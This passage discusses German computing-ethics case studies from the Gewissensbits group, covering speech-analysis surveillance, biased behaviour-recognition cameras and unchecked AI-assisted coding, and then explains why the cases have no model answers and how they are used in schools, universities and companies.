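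Current language models can usually cope with paraphrases and poor spelling, so Martina's two answers would no longer be much of a test. They can also give plausible reasons for a mark, but these may not be the actual reasons, and a candidate who wants to appeal still needs a person with the authority to change the result.

In "Das Assoziationsmodul" (The Association Module), an April 2015 case by Class and Rehak, Antonia has developed a module that detects positive and negative associations in a speaker's choice of words so that a translation can preserve them. A smartphone maker and a retail chain are interested in it, and the chain is planning a mobile contract with free calls. During a break in their meeting, Antonia accidentally overhears the retailer's product manager. He wants to know how often customers mention certain products on the phone, and whether they speak well of them, so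 that he can adjust prices and put pressure on suppliers. He says that customers agree to the data collection when they sign the contract and can uninstall the apps, but the apps are difficult to uninstall.

Class and Rehak also suppose a more sympathetic use, in which permanent speech recognition could let someone who has fallen call for help, and ask what information and consent it would require from users and other people close to them. In the retailer's plan, the person at the other end of the call has signed nothing and gets no free calls. Using the module for statistics instead of translation also makes errors harder to notice. If it mistakes irony for praise in a translation, one of the speakers may object, but nobody will see the sentence in the retailer's statistics. In 2015 the visitors still had to ask how much battery and processing power constant listening would use. Phones can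 now transcribe speech themselves, and general language models can assess its tone without Antonia's module, so there are fewer technical obstacles to analysing people's calls.

"Verhaltenserkennung" (Behaviour Recognition), by Kees and Rehak, dates from October 2014. Hendrik and Franziska work for a security company whose cameras are supposed to raise the alarm when someone's body language differs too much from normal. The company has no suitable footage and no money for actors, so the employees act for the camera, normally in the morning and conspicuously in the afternoon. Franziska, the only woman on the team, does not take part. She then adjusts the learning method until it gives the expected results for these recordings.

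That is a basic error, because the recordings no longer provide an independent test. The system may have learned to spot young men fooling around in an office. In a shopping centre it produces many alerts, mostly about male teenagers. The store detective watches the people it flags very closely and proudly reports that he has caught several of them stealing or scuffling, but crime in the centre has not fallen significantly. His successes are weak evidence that the system works, because he is more likely to catch anyone he watches that closely than a thief the system does not flag.

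Kees and Rehak ask whether the detective is right to call the alerts suspicious. The software measures only how unusual a movement is, and an old woman with a stick might also move differently from young office workers. Calling such movement suspicious is the sort of mistake that worried Weizenbaum. Here a person interprets the result, as the book's introduction describes, but he has no idea how the software arrived at it. Better cameras and models have since made movements much easier to recognise, but that doesn't show that an unusual walk is a sign of crime.

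### Programmers who cannot check their own code

Hendrik and Franziska built their system themselves, but the developer in "Softwareentwicklung mit Kollege KI" (Software Development with Our Colleague AI; Class, Obert and Rehak, spring 2024) has the same trouble as the store detective. André has just joined a small software company. He was weak in statistics, programming and AI, and got through his bachelor's thesis with code from blogs, a sharing platform called CoDev and its free tool, Easy-AI-Code-Pilot. The firm where he wrote the thesis gave him a glowing reference.

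André's team leader, Verena, asks him to write software that forecasts orders for an organic food distributor. He hints that this is not really his strength and tells her how he works. She grins and says everyone does it that way now. André combines code from various sources and has trouble making the pieces fit. He does not strictly separate his training data from his test data. A model tested on data it was trained on can do well and still be useless for forecasting new orders. The results look plausible, time is short, and he ignores his doubts.

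Three weeks later the client's representative, Geraldine, comes to complain that the forecasts made no sense with more recent data. She has looked at the code and found that different parts relied on different features of the data. Verena and the product director ask André for an explanation in front of her.

Class, Obert and Rehak ask who is most at fault. André should have said plainly that he was not qualified, and he should have reported his doubts when he delivered the work. But Verena bears more of the blame. He had told her enough, and she could have given him an experienced colleague or had somebody review the code before the client saw it, but she did neither and then treated the failure as his alone. Class, Obert and Rehak also ask whether CoDev has done enough by displaying a warning about misuse. A warning would not have helped much here, because André already knew that he was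 not qualified.

The tool is still an assistance system, since André decides what to accept. But his position is close to that of a soldier at night who can see only the screen, and so cannot check a suggestion and has no basis for overruling it.

Having another model check the code is an obvious remedy. A July 2025 case on the Gewissensbits list, by Obert and Ullrich, is titled "KI checkt KI checkt KI" (AI Checks AI Checks AI). A second model can find many errors, including André's mistake with the test data. But it can also miss the same errors as the first, and it cannot take Verena's place when the client asks who approved the work.

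By December 2025, letting AI write code and accepting it because it seems to work was known as "vibe coding". "Vibe-Prüfung" (Vibe Check), by Kurz and Weber-Wulff, is about who looks after quality when a team works this way. Class introduced the case as an example of how responsibility within a team can shift. In *Friction, Flow, and the Potential Deskilling Effect of Vibe Coding*, Dias Duran lists unclear responsibility among the risks, along with security holes and "technical debt", meaning shortcuts that make software expensive to change later. She also argues that developers may lose moral as well as technical skill, because they get less used to answering for their work. She proposes deliberate friction, meaning added steps that slow the work down and keep people involved.

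Such a step could have been for André to explain each part of the program to a colleague before delivery. He probably couldn't have done so, and the company would have found this out three weeks before Geraldine did. The explanation would also have used up some of the time the tool had saved, so a manager like Verena would have to support it.

André's assistant was good for small subtasks but left him to join the pieces. Current coding agents can write, connect and test a whole program, and would probably have produced consistent code and decent documentation. But Geraldine recognised how bad the work was partly because it was so messy. A forecast based on a wrong assumption about her business would be just as useless in tidy code, and she might take longer to notice the problem.

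## Why the cases have no model answers, and how they are taught

The 2023 book does not say what Ansgar should do about the weapon. In their introduction, Class and colleagues explain why they leave out model answers, and their advice to teachers follows the same reasoning.

### The argument against model answers

The editors begin with an invented team leader, Ceyda, who has to decide whether to release an immature beta version of her company's prestige project. They argue that people in her position seldom have the time, the place or the right people for discussing such a decision, and can hardly discuss it at all in a very competitive workplace. Team leaders like Ceyda therefore decide alone and get little practice in discussing such decisions.

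Technical education does not provide that practice either. Pupils learn to solve quadratic equations with a formula and program sorting algorithms. The editors also want them to consider what happens when a bank's formula denies somebody credit, or when a sorting algorithm helps an authoritarian regime find its opponents.

Gewissensbits has no model answers because its editors believe people produce ethical insight only by arguing with one another. They write that a well-considered way to act, unlike the solution to an equation, rarely exists before people look for it. They conclude that no algorithm or shortcut can replace the discussion, and that a book with "correct" answers would contradict its own understanding of ethics. They therefore supply only the stories and what they call a package leaflet full of questions.

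The hardest claim to accept is that discussion produces the answers. A question can have a right answer even if no algorithm can find it. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, yet each program either stops or runs forever. Ansgar's question may likewise have a right answer that no procedure can deliver and that his team could miss even after a long and honest discussion.

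The claim also invites a charge of relativism, which the editors reject. If discussion produces the answer, a company that agrees, after discussion, to track schoolchildren would seem to have made the tracking right. The editors write that immoral conduct exists and that not every answer a group reaches is a good one. A person's options may all be right, all be wrong, or include some of both. The editors start from the principle that human dignity is inviolable, which is also the opening sentence of the German constitution.

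This reply answers the objection but weakens the original claim. If an appeal to dignity can show that a group is mistaken, at least part of the standard does not depend on what the group says, and discussion serves more to test answers than to produce them.

The principle of human dignity is much more decisive in some cases than in others. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court relied on it to strike down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers on board. But Ansgar's colleagues could both appeal to it, Sabine because she does not want a machine to kill without human judgement and Ingo because he wants fewer civilians to die. The editors accept that people need practice in applying even widely shared principles, and that the law, the culture and the people involved all matter. Dignity is little help with one of their examples,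 food wrapped in single portions of plastic, which is good for hygiene but bad for the environment.

A more modest argument for leaving the answers out is that pupils have little reason to argue if they can look the answers up. A mathematics teacher withholds solutions from a class for the same reason, although she is sure they exist. The argument does not depend on any view about where moral answers come from. However, it only justifies withholding answers from pupils, and their teacher might find a commentary useful.

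Ralf E. Streibl reviewed the group's first book for the journal of FIfF (2009). He wrote that just under half of its cases came with a short written discussion and the rest with questions. The appendix included a discussion scheme and three papers by students. Streibl agreed that the cases have no single solution, but he wanted more references to literature and to the positions that people take on each problem. He feared that without them participants would argue from gut feeling, especially about topics close to their own lives.

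His objection is good, and the editors could answer it without giving up their principle. They could add a page that explains how supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons argue but gives no verdict. It would help a computing teacher who has never studied ethics and has to tell a new argument from a familiar mistake.

### Coy on proof and dialogue

In a 2018 speech, Coy explains why computer scientists expect a solution. He traces the habit to Euclid, who derived geometry from a few axioms. Leibniz hoped to settle disputes between people in a similar way, and David Hilbert later wanted an axiomatic basis for arithmetic. Kurt Gödel then proved that no such basis can be both complete and free of contradictions, but the style of thinking survived and passed into computing. Coy calls it monological because a mathematician can finish a proof alone, without being distracted by somebody following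 a different thought.

Coy also criticises Plato. In his view, many of Plato's dialogues only look like conversations, since a young pupil usually ends up telling Socrates that he is quite right. He sees this as a pattern for modern schools and universities, though he thinks its influence is weakening. A case with a model answer could easily turn into the same kind of lesson, with the teacher steering the class towards the printed answer.

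Coy prefers the critical thinking tradition, which is more common in American, British and Scandinavian teaching than in German. It combines sound logic with openness to what others say. He also borrows from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who described dialogue as a way for people of good will to reach an understanding. In Coy's version, participants must accept that there are facts, avoid contradicting themselves, and disclose their interests, at least when asked. They may not lie to the group to push a decision through. These rules also answer the charge of relativism, because a group that breaks them has not justified its conclusion.

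In Coy's experience, most discussions of a case begin the same way. The three or four participants say that everything is clear. Somebody asks one of them to explain what is clear, and as soon as that person has done so, another objects that it wasn't like that at all. He once spent three quarters of an hour with GI's president just establishing what a supposedly clear case was about. They hadn't found a solution by then, but they had understood a good deal.

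Coy wants such discussions to end in consensus so that people can act together. That suits a development team, which eventually has to release its software or hold it back, but it suits a class less well because a group under pressure to agree may follow its most confident member. Weber-Wulff tells her own students that they need not agree.

Coy also mentioned a system that collected arguments on controversial questions from a search engine. He called the idea sick and said it would not work. Students can now get such arguments from a language model in seconds, along with a recommendation for what Ansgar should do, so leaving model answers out of the book no longer keeps them from students. That is a reason to give class discussion more weight than anything students hand in afterwards, because a student who reads out arguments from a phone still has to defend them when a classmate objects.

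### Problems that one person cannot solve

Nearly every case is about what one employee should do, which can make an institution's failure look like a test of that employee's character. For example, in "Zusammenwachsen" (Growing Together), a 2015 case by Kurz and Rehak, a doctoral student named Angus is about to try out a new method of linking databases when he realises that the test data are health records from an insolvent company. A competitor may buy the company if his method works. Nine of the ten questions are about Angus, including whether he should go public and whether it matters that he is still on probation. None of the ten is about how insolvency law should treat health records, or who should have checked the transfer before a doctoral student saw the data.

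If a group concludes that Angus should refuse, his employer can give the task to someone else. Matthias faces a similar limit at the health office, where the main problem is slow procurement. A class that discusses only the two men's courage could conclude that better people would have solved both problems.

There is still good reason to begin with individuals, because institutions act through people and a student is more likely to end up in Angus's position than to draft an insolvency law. In an article for the journal of FIfF (2010), Stefan Klumpp and Constanze Kurz, both members of the specialist group, also defend giving the characters names and short biographies. They draw on the philosopher Schopenhauer to argue that people judge an action morally by putting themselves in somebody else's place, and that a name and a few details make this easier.

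The format also leaves room for wider questions. In Weber-Wulff's two English scenarios on the Gewissensbits website, the first question is who the actors are, with a warning that some may be unnamed and that not everyone named is truly involved. In Angus's case, this question would quickly lead to the insolvency administrator, the data protection authority and the patients. "Zukunftsvisionen" (Visions of the Future), from 2017, describes a couple in a future democracy who suspect that the app that informs them before each vote is adapting to how they have voted. Its questions are broader still and mostly concern institutions, such as what role parliament would keep if citizens voted on everything. Teachers who use the more personal cases can add such a question.

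### A lesson at school

The teaching chapter of the 2023 book has detailed instructions for schools, which Class, Kurz and Weber-Wulff first published in 2020 in *LOG IN*, a journal for computing teachers. They think the cases best suit the upper years of secondary school. Under GI's recommended standards for those years, pupils should analyse how computer systems, individuals and society affect one another, and judge opportunities, risks and possible misuse. Younger pupils can use the cases too, since the standards for years 8 to 10 already include assessing questions in case studies.

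A lesson needs at least 90 minutes, preferably more, and can run over two days. The teacher spends no more than 15 minutes introducing the subject, for example with the Ethical Compass. Pupils then form groups of three to five, and each group receives a case on paper, if necessary with a glossary of technical terms. The teacher can hand out the questions immediately or hold them back so that pupils look for the ethical problems themselves.

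Students first read the case alone for 15 to 20 minutes. They then discuss it in groups for about 30 minutes and make a poster that presents the case and sketches a possible solution. The authors advise teachers to remind groups about the poster now and then. At the end, each group has about five minutes to explain its case to the class and say what the characters could or should do.

With the longer reading time, 25 of the 90 minutes remain for presentations, which is enough for five groups if no time is lost between them. A class of 28 in groups of four has seven groups and would need 35 minutes, so most teachers will want the second day.

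The individual reading time matters because it lets pupils form an opinion before the first person speaks. The authors have repeatedly observed that each pupil expects the case to have a simple solution, and that members of the same group often have completely different solutions in mind. These differences only come out if pupils have already formed an opinion. The group then has to deal with the disagreement because it must put something on the poster. The class therefore hears several answers from pupils, but none has the authority of a printed solution.

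### Seminars, exercises and staff meetings

Not every computing degree has a compulsory ethics course, so the editors suggest fitting a similar session into other courses, such as those on software engineering or those taken before an internship. In another version, the lecturer assigns each group a character. The group discusses the case only from that character's point of view and presents that view, and then the whole class debates the results. With the weapon case, someone who dislikes the military might have to argue for Ansgar. However, the method only represents people who appear in the story, so a lecturer would have to add a group for the civilians near the vehicle.

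For a full course, the editors recommend handing out the cases without the questions, which the lecturer keeps for when the discussion stalls. They also advise limiting class size, because students are more reluctant to speak in a large group. The course begins with a 90-minute introduction to the main ethical theories, using classic examples such as the trolley problem, in which one or more people die depending on whether somebody acts. This introduction partly addresses Streibl's worry about gut feeling.

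Students then choose topics, with matching cases, from areas such as social media, weapons, financial markets or social scoring. Each student gives a talk of about 45 minutes, ending with two or three theses that the group discusses for another 45 minutes. Each also writes a paper of 10 to 15 pages, which another participant reviews. The Technical University of Munich offers the seminar in this form. It has 12 places and always attracts more than a hundred applicants, sometimes as many as 350.

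At HTW Berlin, a university of applied sciences, one exercise in a software engineering course uses the cases. Weber-Wulff (2023) describes the exercise for the winter term of 2023/24 in *Ethical Software Engineering*. She assigns students at random to groups of four or five, and each group chooses a scenario and discusses it in light of the Ethical Guidelines. The group draws a picture that explains the dilemma, presents it at the end of the session and has a week to write a two- to three-page summary. If the members disagree, the summary must reflect all sides. Each student must also say what, "if anything", they learned from the exercise.

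*Case Studies of Ethical Questions* describes an older exercise at the same university, which Kleinen based on the 2004 version of the guidelines. Groups of three or four students discuss and present a scenario, though Kleinen does not say which collection the scenarios come from. Each student then writes their own reflection on how the guidelines apply. This is more work for the lecturer, but it shows what each student can do, whereas a joint summary may be the work of the two most diligent members.

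For companies, the editors propose discussing cases at regular staff meetings or in journal clubs, where employees normally discuss new research papers. Klumpp and Kurz report in their article for FIfF that the specialist group also tried out many cases in full-day workshops. People with years of professional experience joined in eagerly and spoke more than students did about personal constraints, and above all about cost and time. Ceyda faces these same pressures, which a class of 17-year-olds may well underestimate.

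Discussing a case can be harder in a staff meeting than in a classroom, because the manager who sets the deadlines may be in the room. Coy's rule about disclosing interests is hard for an employee on a temporary contract to follow. A fictional case helps because a programmer can criticise Verena for neglecting André without accusing anybody present. But a team that talks only about Verena may never discuss its own deadlines.

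### What is known about learning

Most of the published evidence comes from people who write the cases and teach with them. Klumpp and Kurz describe the discussions as committed and sometimes heated. They write that computing students at first search for an algorithm that will solve the case, and over time learn to accept that there is none. This is believable, and it agrees with what Coy and the editors report. But students who stop asking for the solution may have understood something about ethics, or they may only have learned what the lecturer likes to hear.

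The group carried out one evaluation, after several courses and workshops. It asked whether the characters and their stories were credible and easy to understand, and used participants' suggestions to revise the cases. This helps with writing cases, but it does not show whether anyone argued better afterwards. Klumpp and Kurz themselves say that the seminars aim to sharpen judgement and do not guarantee moral conduct at work.

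The editors treat the applications in Munich as a sign of great interest in the subject. At the peak, about 29 students applied for each place. This figure would be more informative alongside those for other seminars, since students may apply for several at once or just need the credits. It also reflects what students expected before they had discussed any cases. The 12 who get in may be unusually keen, so even good results from this seminar might not carry over to a compulsory course.

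Despite his criticism, Streibl reviewed the 2009 book favourably in the journal of FIfF, calling it useful, readable and a source of material for teachers planning discussions. The computer magazine *c't* called it a small book of great use in its headline, and the daily *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* reviewed it in March 2010, according to notices on the Gewissensbits website. The 2023 collection by Class and colleagues was reviewed in *c't* and the media education journal *merz*, among others. Good reviews suggest that a book is worth trying in class, but they don't show whether students learn from it.

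A proper test would be fairly easy to set up. A lecturer with two parallel classes could discuss cases with one and give the other a lecture on the same topics. Before and after, all students would write about a case they had not seen, and markers who did not know which class each student was in would score the texts. The markers would not need model answers, because they would not have to agree with a student's conclusion. They could count how many affected people the student had noticed and check whether the student had answered the best objection to their own view. Repeating the task six months later would show whether any gain had lasted.

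Finding out whether former students act differently at work would be much harder. Researchers would have to follow them for years, and few would face a choice as stark as Ansgar's. Some who spoke up would do so in private, and their employers would have little reason to tell anyone.
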